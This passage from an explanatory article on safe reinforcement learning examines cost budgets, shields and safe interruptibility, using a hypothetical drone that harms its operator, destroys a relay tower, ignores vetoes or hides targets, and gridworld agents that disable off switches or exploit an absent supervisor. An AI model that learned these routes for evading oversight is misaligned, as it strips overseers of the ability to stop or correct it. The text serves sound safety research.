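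Real implementations don't solve the update exactly either. They replace the reward and cost with straight-line approximations around the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that these approximations match the true value and slope at the current policy but can be wrong further away. The algorithm also estimates everything from a limited number of runs. A policy can therefore end up outside the feasible set, and CPO may then have to ignore reward for an update and only reduce cost. Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state.

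In the CPO experiments, simulated robots ran in a circle while staying inside a narrow zone, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept costs close to the limit throughout training, and almost exactly at it in the simplest tasks. A multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it along the way. With that method, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run after about 350 updates, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could increase.

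An agent could also discover a profitable new way to interfere with oversight during training. It would then keep using it until the multiplier caught up, as the drone did for its first five rounds. Achiam and colleagues tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, which kept the simplest robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward. They also point out that the multiplier would later come down, and the agent could then learn something new.

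### What a budget allows

The drone policy that harms the operator in 10% of missions is a correct solution to the problem the designer wrote down, rather than a loophole, and a better algorithm would find it more reliably. Wagner and colleagues argue that positive budgets suit "soft" limits on things like wear or battery use, where some amount is acceptable, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable.

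An ordinary cost limit can leave an agent room to disable oversight, and how much room depends on what the cost counts. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses a limit of 25 units per 1,000-step episode in Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. Suppose a designer used the same limit for oversight, with a cost of 1 for every step on which the oversight channel is down. The agent could disable the channel for the last 25 steps of every episode, or for all of one episode in forty. If the cost counted only the act of disabling the channel, the agent could do that at the start of every episode and use just 1 of the 25 units.

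Gattami and colleagues describe a stricter version that limits the expected cost at each time step separately. This would stop an agent from saving its budget for the end of an episode, but the limit still applies to an average over runs.

If nobody can replace the operator, a 10% chance per mission of losing the operator makes the loss more likely than not within seven missions. This doesn't show up in training, because every episode begins with the channel working again. Theoretical guarantees can also fail to account for it. Gattami and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the best policy for discounted rewards, but they assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows, which is false if a destroyed tower stays destroyed.

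An agent can also choose when to use its budget. Suppose the operator vetoes only one mission in ten, and the drone can tell in advance which one, perhaps because the target is near a village. Always obeying would earn 9 points on average. If the drone harms the operator only on the missions the operator would veto, its average cost is 0.1, which is within the budget, and it earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9. No veto ever stops a strike, even though the channel works in 90% of missions. So a budget that looks small can cover every occasion on which oversight matters.

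Researchers have proposed several stricter kinds of limit, and *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ones. One, often called a chance constraint, is the limit on the probability of failure described earlier. The drone's cost can only be 0 or 1, so a 10% limit on the probability of any cost is the same as a budget of 0.1.

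A tail-risk constraint limits the average cost over the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. If the drone disables the channel in 1% of missions, those missions all fall within the worst tenth and bring its average cost to 0.1, so a limit of 0.1 still allows this rate. *TRC* (2023) presents a trust-region method that uses this type of constraint. Such a constraint helps most when some runs are much worse than others. With an all-or-nothing cost, it is equivalent to a smaller budget for the average cost over all runs.

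*Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) imposes the limit on every state that the agent can reach. Whatever the agent does in that state, the expected future cost must stay below the limit. Harming the operator always has a cost of 1, so the drone could never do it, not even one time in a hundred. This also prevents the drone from harming the operator only on rare missions, because low costs on common missions no longer offset high costs on rare ones.

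| Limit on the drone | Missions with the channel disabled | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.1 | 10% | 5.4 |
| Probability of any cost at most 10% | 10% | 5.4 |
| Average cost in the worst tenth of missions at most 0.1 | 1% | 5.04 |
| Expected cost at most 0.1 after every act, in every reachable state | 0% | 5 |
| No cost, with probability one | 0% | 5 |

A stricter guarantee makes this drone give up at most 0.4 points, but the loss can be much larger when the channel sometimes fails by accident. If flying carries a small risk of losing radio contact and the cost function counts any loss of contact, the guarantee in the bottom row keeps the drone on the ground. The limit on every reachable state would let it fly as long as the risk stayed below 10%. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two cars that meet in a narrow corridor. Entering is always somewhat risky, so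 a rule based only on the state would forbid it, while their rule allows a car to enter and learn to negotiate safely.

Their method reduced collisions by 33% for a simulated four-legged robot among moving obstacles, and at least halved violations in a driving simulator, without much loss of reward. So it was still far from enforcing its constraint everywhere, likely because the training updates still weight each state by how often the agent visits it, which gives rare states little influence on what the agent learns.

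Setting the budget to zero creates other problems. Wagner and colleagues point out that the multiplier can then never fall, because the measured cost is never below the limit. If the multiplier starts too low, it permits unsafe behaviour, and if it grows too high, the agent becomes permanently overcautious. They use a small example to show a different weakness in CPO. An agent can enter a second state, where one action is safe and the other incurs a cost. The best policy is to enter and act safely. But an agent that starts by choosing at random can reduce its cost fastest by not entering, and CPO never learns to enter more often than it did at first. A drone trained this way might learn to avoid missions instead of learning to obey its operator.

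### What constraints can express that a reward cannot

A constraint does let a designer state some goals that no ordinary reward can. The drone shows why. If it harms the operator with probability p, its expected return under any reward function is

(1 − p)·R_obey + p·R_harm

which is a straight line in p. The return is highest at p = 0, or at p = 1, or is the same everywhere. No choice of the two rewards makes 10% better than both 0% and 100%, but a budget of 0.1 does.

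Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They consider a goal that ranks policies by the constrained quantity until it reaches its threshold, and by reward after that. Except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold, no single reward that depends only on the current state and action ranks all policies the same way. It is easy to find a reward that makes any one deterministic policy optimal. They require the whole ranking to match because, they argue, training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

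*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives five conditions on preferences under which a single reward is enough. One of them, independence, implies that a random mixture of two outcomes is never better than the better of the two. A designer who would rather have an operator harmed in 10% of missions than in either 0% or 100% violates this condition. That might be a problem with the budget rather than with rewards, because it is hard to think of anyone who has this preference. The designer presumably wants zero harm, and an ordinary reward can express that with a penalty above 4.

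The limitation also depends on what the state includes. Jiang and colleagues add the cost so far to the state and subtract a penalty from the reward once the total passes the limit. They prove that an ordinary reward-maximizing learner will then satisfy an expected-cost or chance constraint if the penalty is large enough. With an unlimited penalty, it satisfies the constraint on every run.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a deterministic example. An agent has two actions in each of two states, and the designer accepts any policy that uses a different action in each state. No single reward makes both acceptable policies optimal without also making the unacceptable ones optimal. Two constraints are enough to rule out the unacceptable policies. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of times the agent uses the second action must be at least 2 and at most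 8. Always using that action gives 10 and never using it gives 0, so both unacceptable policies violate a constraint.

Miura also proves that constraints can separate any acceptable set of deterministic policies from any unacceptable set, as long as no acceptable policy visits states and takes actions with exactly the same frequencies as an unacceptable one. The proof uses at most one constraint per unacceptable policy. In principle, then, some set of constraints would exclude every form of interference with the drone's operator. But the construction requires a complete list of unacceptable policies, and the designer's original problem is that nobody has such a list.

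The constraint can't discourage an act that the cost function leaves out. Such an act has zero cost, so its combined reward r − λ·c is just r, whatever the value of λ. Suppose the drone's cost counts only harm to the operator. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy harms the operator in 10% of missions and destroys the tower in the rest, averaging 8.1 points. A stricter limit doesn't help, as in the ten-site mission. With a budget of zero, the drone destroys the tower every time and earns 8.

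The omission would be hard to notice during training. With a budget of 0.1, the multiplier settles at 1 instead of 4, because harming the operator now earns only 1 point more than the best act with no cost. The average cost still equals the budget. An engineer watching these two numbers would see a constraint that is easier to meet than before, and could reasonably see that as an improvement.

### How well the algorithms keep to their limits

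In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that became one of the most popular benchmarks in the field. Ji, Zhang and colleagues introduced its main successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in a 2023 paper of the same name, along with a library of 16 algorithms. A robot might have to reach a series of goals, push a box or run forward, and it incurs costs for collisions, entering hazardous areas or moving too fast. Safety-Gymnasium's designers built it around budgets for expected total cost, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

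Wagner and colleagues used it to test a budget of zero. They trained ten existing algorithms and their own, SB-TRPO, for 20 million steps on each task, with five random starting points. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve a set fraction of the greatest possible reduction in cost and lets the rest of the update improve reward. The table shows the percentage of episodes without any violation near the end of training, and the average reward across episodes, counting those with a violation as zero. In the first task, a robot must reach goals among many hazards. In the second, a one-legged robot must hop forward without going too fast.

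| Algorithm | Reaching goals: no violation | Reward | Hopping: no violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian (multiplier) | 47% | 1.3 | 58% | 510 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian (multiplier) | 79% | 0.09 | 60% | 72 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 100% | 880 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 100% | 860 |

On the hopping task, CPO and SB-TRPO essentially satisfied the constraint. On the harder task, CPO was the safest of the four algorithms, but its negative reward means it made no useful progress towards the goals. Across the four tasks that involved reaching goals or pushing boxes, even the safest algorithm broke the rule in at least 7% of episodes. Results also varied a lot between training runs. The multiplier methods' averages on the hopping task combine some runs that were nearly always safe with others that almost never were.

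The researchers then raised the limit from 0 to 15 for the existing algorithms. On the easier tasks, the agents became less safe in line with the new limit and earned little extra reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more and were clearly less safe. So learned policies do tend to be as unsafe as the limit allows, even when they gain very little reward from it.

These figures describe policies near the end of training, and Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation, where violations hurt nobody. Other work measures violations during training. *CAPSULE* (2026) ran ten test episodes after every training update. On a hopping task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the most violations of the methods compared, and it earned more reward because it ignored the constraints, so a ranking by reward alone would have favored it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety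 Filtering* (2025) reports that adding a filter that overrides unsafe actions greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, with no loss of performance compared with constrained learning alone.

A policy that satisfies its constraint in training may break it in a different setting. Kwon, Lamp and Feng trained eight constrained-learning algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes (*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on nine others whose bodies responded differently. They aimed to keep blood glucose within a healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk score below 5.

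| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk score, training patient | Risk score, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87% | 77% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85% | 75% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 83% | 74% | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient but missed both on the new patients, and the eighth did badly on all of them. Training on one patient is a severe test, and a more varied group would probably have narrowed the gap. The tests also ran for seven simulated days instead of one, which may explain part of the drop, and the targets are clinical measures that correlate with the training cost but aren't identical to it. Still, in any CMDP the constraint is an average over the situations that arise in training, so meeting it there doesn't guarantee anything about other situations. For the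 drone, one such situation would be a new operator with different habits.

None of this research measures interference with an overseer. In Safety-Gymnasium, the costs concern speed, obstacles, hazardous areas, boundary walls, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for robot control, adds disturbances to the robot's inputs and sensor readings, but nobody in it is watching the robot or able to stop it. The closest exception is AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny environments that DeepMind released in 2017 and that *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists among the standard benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. One of these environments contains a button that disables the agent's off switch, but it evaluates the agent's behaviour with a hidden score instead of giving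 the agent a cost to keep within a budget.

Building a suitable test would not take much programming. Ji and colleagues say that a custom Safety-Gymnasium environment needs only about 100 lines of code, and a simulated operator with a stop button would be no harder to add than a gremlin, one of the suite's moving obstacles. Writing the cost function would be harder. A simulator can easily detect a collision, but a robot that parks where the operator can't see it may be interfering with oversight or may just have stopped there.

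## Do shields that block actions leave other routes open?

A shield sits outside the agent and checks each action, blocking or replacing any that would break a formal safety rule, whereas a budget limits the agent's average harm. The agent can learn by almost any method, because the shield doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. If someone can write the right rule, a shield looks like a good way to protect an oversight channel.

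### How to build a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains its method with the example of a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres, and an agent opens and closes the inlet valve, trying to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

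The designer starts by writing these rules in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added symbols for time. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second here:

G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))

The third line means if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. The fourth line does the same for opening. Software then converts the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that reads what happens at each step and enters an error state if anything breaks a rule.

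Next, the designer writes an abstract model of the environment. For the tank, the designer only needs to know that between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The model can leave out energy use. It may include behaviour that the real tank never shows, but it must include everything the real tank can do.

The software then treats the problem as a game in which the agent tries to stay out of the error state and the environment can make any move the model allows. To find the states from which the agent can always succeed, the software starts with every state that breaks no rule. It then repeatedly removes any state where no action is certain to lead to another remaining state, until no such states are left. The remaining states are called the winning region.

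At run time, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in the winning region. In the tank example, it stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, so the tank could overflow several steps later.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe. Spieker (2021), in *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, calls these action masking and action replacement. Masking usually happens inside the agent's neural network, by setting the scores of forbidden actions to zero. Replacement needs no access to the network, but it must stay on after training because the agent may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

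Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous actions such as steering. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and limits how fast h can fall. Suppose a drone must stay at least 50 metres from a tower, h is its distance minus 50, and h may shrink by at most 10% per step. At 100 metres, the drone can move up to 5 metres closer in one step. At 60 metres, it can move only 1 metre closer. The allowed move keeps shrinking as the drone approaches, so it never reaches the 50-metre limit. If the agent chooses an action that would break this rule, the filter usually substitutes the nearest allowed action. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) suggests the same kind of substitution for shields with continuous actions.

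### What a shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds at every step of every run, including the first steps of training, however badly the agent chooses. Their proof depends on the model allowing everything the environment actually does, and on the labels the shield reads, such as "level above 99", being correct.

If the environment does something that the model excludes, such as the tank leaking 3 litres per second, the construction counts the game as won and the shield allows every action from then on. That makes sense in a proof about environments that match the model, but it is a bad default for oversight, because an agent that can make the model fail once is unrestricted afterwards. A designer could instead have the shield stop the agent when the model fails.

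The same kind of rule gives a much weaker guarantee when it is enforced through a cost in training instead of a shield. In *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues wrote rules for a small wheeled robot, such as not turning back and forth on the spot, and assigned a cost of 1 to each violation. They consider it "almost impossible" to produce a policy with no violations this way, so they allow a limited total cost. Their robot learns to break the rules rarely, whereas a correct shield would prevent every violation.

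Some shields limit the probability of breaking a rule instead of ruling it out. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) proves that its shield keeps this probability within the limit during training and testing, provided the designer knows the parts of the environment relevant to safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to uncertain models. Its shield tracks how much risk the agent may still take and allows a choice only if the expected remaining risk stays within that amount.

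They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the shield allows every policy that satisfies the limit. This is usually an advantage, because the shield never restricts an agent more than necessary. But a limit of 1% also permits a policy that deliberately disables the oversight channel in 1% of missions, as a budget of 0.01 would.

### Three rules for the drone

In the earlier example with one missile site, harming the operator earned the drone 9 points, destroying the tower 8, ignoring its receiver 7, and obeying an average of 5. Suppose the drone can also keep its camera pointed away from the target until it fires, so that the operator sees nothing to veto. This earns the drone 6 points, after a 4-point deduction for effort. The table shows what a perfectly accurate shield would allow under three rules.

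| Rule | Harm the operator | Destroy the tower | Ignore the receiver | Hide the target | Best option left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never harm the operator | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Destroy the tower (8) |
| Never damage the tower | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Harm the operator (9) |
| The link from operator to drone always works | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Harm the operator (9) |
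| All three | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Hide the target (6) |

The first two rules forbid particular kinds of damage, and the drone switches to another act, as it did with penalties. The third rule is better because it requires the link to stay intact. That rules out every way of breaking it, including jamming the signal or flying behind a mountain, even if nobody had thought of those.

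A radio link can work even when nobody is at the other end, so the third rule allows the drone to harm the operator. A broader rule might be "an operator who can see the target can always stop the strike". That would cover all four acts, but the shield would need to know what the operator can see and whether the operator can respond.

Even the narrow version requires a detailed model, because the link depends on distance, terrain, the drone's battery, the tower's power supply and the software that handles incoming messages. The shield also has to plan ahead. If the drone would lose contact four seconds after entering a valley but needs five seconds to turn around, the shield must block it from entering.

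If the model includes an enemy that can jam the signal at any time, no action can guarantee that the link will keep working. The winning region is then empty, and the shield has no safe action to offer even before take-off. The designer could leave jamming out of the model, but the guarantee would then not apply if jamming occurred. Limiting the probability of losing the link would be more realistic, but it would require an estimate of the probability of jamming, which may be unavailable.

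Changing the rule to "never fire unless the link is working" may be easier. The drone can always obey this rule by not firing, and it would gain nothing by destroying the tower, as in the version of the story where it needs a "go". It could still gain by harming the operator, unless the link test required the operator to reply.

The shields described here also can't enforce a rule with no deadline, such as "the link always comes back eventually". They handle only rules whose violations show up after a finite time, and however long an outage has lasted, the link could still come back later. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) shows that under rules like this there may be no best policy. It constructs nearly optimal policies that pursue reward for a set number of steps, without making the rule impossible to satisfy, and only then start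 working to satisfy it. A drone could similarly do all its rewarded work with the link down and restore the link afterwards. Requiring the link to come back within three seconds would close this loophole.

The shield also needs a sensor for the link. The tower could send a signal every second, and the shield could treat the link as working if the signal arrives. This would detect a destroyed tower, but it wouldn't show that the operator's console works or that a veto would stop the weapon. The absence of a veto doesn't help either, because the operator may have no objection.

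### Shields with unreliable sensors

Recent experiments show how much less effective shields are when they can't observe the state directly. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested several shields on simulated tasks where the effects of actions were known but the sensors made mistakes. In one task, an aircraft had to use a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. In another, an agent had to avoid obstacles on a grid with 50 states, but its sensors gave only three different readings.

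One of their shields keeps a single best estimate of how likely each state is. A more cautious shield uses a range of estimates consistent with the data, and allows an action only if the action is likely enough to be safe under all of them. A run is "stuck" if the shield blocks every action. The table gives results from 200 runs per condition, with each shield set to minimise failures.

| Task and shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
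|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, single estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing, range of estimates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles, single estimate | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacles, range of estimates | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The cautious shield failed less often on both tasks, but on the obstacle task this was largely because it stopped the agent from doing anything. A quarter of taxiing runs still failed, so these shields fell far short of the absolute guarantee that Alshiekh and colleagues prove for accurate labels.

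A third task is closer to the drone's problem. A vehicle had to avoid running out of fuel or hitting an obstacle, and Scarbro and Mangal removed the readings that directly showed whether it had crashed or had any fuel left. The cautious shield required too much computation for this task. A version based on sampling needed less computation and had no failures at its safest setting, but it got stuck in every run. A simple shield that used only the current reading finished about 97% of runs safely at a less strict setting. A shield can therefore still be useful when safety information is hidden, but the most cautious method may be the wrong choice.

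The formal guarantee also weakens with each step. In this method, if each allowed action has at least a 95% chance of being safe, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.95^20, or about 36%. This is a lower bound, and the true chance may be much higher.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) suggests taking another reading, halting or alerting a human operator when a shield gets stuck. Alerting the operator is sensible for an aircraft on a taxiway, but a drone that is stuck because it may have lost contact with its operator can't rely on that. It needs a safe action it can take alone, such as returning to base without firing.

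### Learned models and large environments

If nobody knows how likely the link is to fail, the designer can try to estimate the probability from data. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues sampled the effects of each action in each state of several small simulated environments, including versions of Pac-Man, from 10 to 20,000 times. They compared a shield that treats the measured frequencies as exact with one that allows for sampling error. The first often missed the required level of safety when data were limited. The second met that level whenever they could build the shield, but with few samples the uncertainty was sometimes too great to build one. They measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, averaged over three training runs, so the test couldn't detect rare failures.

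Rare failures are a concern for oversight because no number of samples can prove that an action never breaks the link. If a manoeuvre leaves the link intact in all of 20,000 trials, the standard 95% confidence interval still allows a failure rate of up to about 1 in 5,400. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues deal with this by assuming that they know either which outcomes are possible or a minimum probability for every possible outcome. An agent looking for a way to avoid vetoes might find an event too rare to satisfy the second assumption.

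Other methods learn the shield's safety estimates and don't need a full model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, training was much safer than with a shield that checks one step at a time, and the agent performed the task equally well. However, the guarantee then depends on the learned estimate. *ProSh* (2025) states this condition for its own method, and its theory covers only environments without randomness.

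Shields also become harder to build as the number of states grows. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) built shields for agents that can't see everything around them. Such a shield must account for every set of states the agent might be in, and the number of these sets can grow exponentially. On one grid, building a single shield took 1 second with 37 states and 6,314 seconds with 257 states, and timed out with 401. When they divided the 401-state grid into parts and built a shield for each, the whole process took 1,605 seconds. They also handled a pursuit task with 49,235 states in 4,601 seconds.

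These improvements are useful, but the environments are still tiny compared with anything that includes a real operator. Dividing up the problem also requires parts that cover every state and a model that includes every possible transition. The researchers warn that the agent may break the rule if the model doesn't match the real environment.

### Does someone have to list every way the link can fail?

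The main objection to shields is that they still depend on the designer's foresight. The designer needs a model of everything that could break the link, instead of the list of harmful acts that penalties require. If nobody realised that the drone could ignore its receiver, the shield would allow it to, because the model would still show the link as working. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

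The best reply is that a rule about a state covers every act that leads to it, whether or not anyone listed the act. In the water tank example, the software calculated the limit "don't open the valve above 93 litres" from the flow rates and the rule against overflowing, without the designer having to write it. Software using a model of radio signals and terrain would likewise identify thousands of flight paths that cut the link, including combinations of harmless-looking moves. Someone listing forbidden acts would miss most of these paths.

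The model can also err on the side of caution. If the designer doesn't know whether a manoeuvre could break the link, the model can include that possibility, and the shield will block the manoeuvre. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* describes a way to reduce this caution by starting with a small set of safe states and expanding it as data allow the system to certify more. This approach resembles Yudkowsky's proposal to restrict an AI to approved strategies, and it has the same drawback.

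The reply works better when the rule protects the radio link than when it protects the operator's attention and judgment. Engineers understand radio links well enough to model most physical ways of breaking them, and a sensor can detect many failures. They have no comparable model of how an operator's attention declines after fifty requests, or of which camera angles would mislead someone. A shield could limit the drone to ten requests an hour, but that rule also restricts only one kind of action, and the drone could look for a different action with the same effect.

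Even an accurate shield doesn't change the drone's incentive to avoid vetoes, so training will tend to find any mistake in the shield's model that lets the drone avoid them with little loss of reward.

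## Can an agent be trained to disregard interruptions?

An agent has no reason to avoid interruptions if its training never teaches it that they lower its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) works out when such training is possible. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The humans only wanted to keep the robot dry, but their interruptions became part of the task it was learning.

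### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. When a human presses the button, another policy, such as "stop moving", takes over. The agent then acts as follows:

probability of action a in state s = θ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is 1 if a human has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that pressing it works. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents and points out that this operation works on any policy. The difficulty is what the agent learns while humans keep interrupting it.

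An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, its own policy approaches the best policy for a world with no further interruptions. A safely interruptible warehouse robot would keep going outside, and humans would keep carrying it in when it rained.

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions without touching a button. In a small example with a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, for a total of 1.8, or 1 at every step by passing through a second state, for a total of 2. If humans interrupt it in the second state at least half the time, and it earns nothing for an interrupted step, the second route is worth at most 1.75. An agent that learns this stays where it is, so humans never interrupt it.

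Whether an agent learns this depends on a detail of the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

Q-learning target: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

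Sarsa target: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next

Suppose the robot steps outside and a human stops it. Sarsa updates its estimate for going outside using the next action, "stop", which earns no reward, so the estimate falls. Q-learning updates the estimate using the best action available outside, carrying a box, even though the robot didn't get to do it. It learns from the interruption only that stopping earns no reward. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if the next action in its update is drawn from the agent's own policy, as though no human had intervened.

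The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. If humans always stopped the robot outdoors, it would never learn the reward for carrying a box, so θ has to start below 1 and approach it slowly. One schedule is θ = 1 − c/log(t) after t steps, with c at most 1. If c is 1, about 7% of button presses still fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows learning.

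Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic computable environment. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. Hudson objects that the approach only covers environments whose states leave out the agent and the shutdown signal. The proofs would therefore not apply to an agent that could rewrite its own override code.

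### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test with an off switch that the agent can disable. The agent walks through a warehouse, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 at the goal. It has to cross a narrow corridor, where one tile has a 50% chance of interrupting it. If interrupted, it stays on that tile until the run ends at step 100. A button off the direct route disables the interruption.

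Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps and pressing the button adds 4. Ignoring discounting, an agent that walks straight ahead earns 44 points half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −28. An agent that presses the button first earns 40 every time. The designers want an agent that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them, so their hidden score counts only the runs without an interruption. On that score, an agent that presses the button averages 40, while one that walks straight ahead averages 44.

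The researchers trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly based on the rewards it collects, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions. But this result depended on recording the move the agent actually made when an interruption overrode a move to the left. If the researchers had recorded "left", Rainbow would have learned that moving left from that tile often fails, and pressing the button would have looked worthwhile.

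Rainbow disregards interruptions, but not punishments. In another gridworld from the same suite, a supervisor is present in half of all runs, and the agent loses 30 points if it takes a shortcut while the supervisor is there. Both agents learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. A punishment changes the reward, and Q-learning responds to that as any other algorithm does.

An agent that disregards interruptions also has no reason to protect its off switch. If a button that disabled the switch lay on the shortest path to the goal, a Q-learning agent would step on it.

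### When the agent's action isn't the one it chose

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study a much wider range of overrides. They add to an MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that an agent with policy π carries out action a in state s, and call the result a modified-action MDP. It can represent vetoes, shields and worn-out motors. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects an agent's neural network before letting it proceed.

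An agent can escape such overrides in two ways. It can steer towards states with less supervision, as the drone does when it destroys the tower. It can also adopt a policy that doesn't trigger the override, for example by appearing harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a filter trained to block actions.

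Which of these an agent learns depends on how the algorithm values the future:

| Algorithm | Value of the next state | Steers away from overrides | Shapes its policy to escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Its best action | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action the agent actually carries out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Not estimated; compares total rewards | Yes | Yes |

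Virtual Sarsa is essentially the modified Sarsa of Orseau and Armstrong. Neither its target nor Q-learning's includes P_A, so both algorithms have the same equations and solutions as in the environment without overrides. Langlois and Everitt prove that both algorithms converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified the agent's actions, as long as training covers every state and action infinitely often.

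Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. It accounts for overrides when it learns the value of later states, but picks its current action as if it were certain to carry that action out. In some environments its equations have no solution. Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and move towards the ones that earn the most reward. They don't use the structure of the environment, so they favour any behaviour that raises the total, including deceiving a supervisor.

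Leike and colleagues had instead explained their results by noting that Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy and still ignores overrides, so this distinction alone doesn't determine whether an algorithm ignores them.

### An agent that behaves well only in simulation

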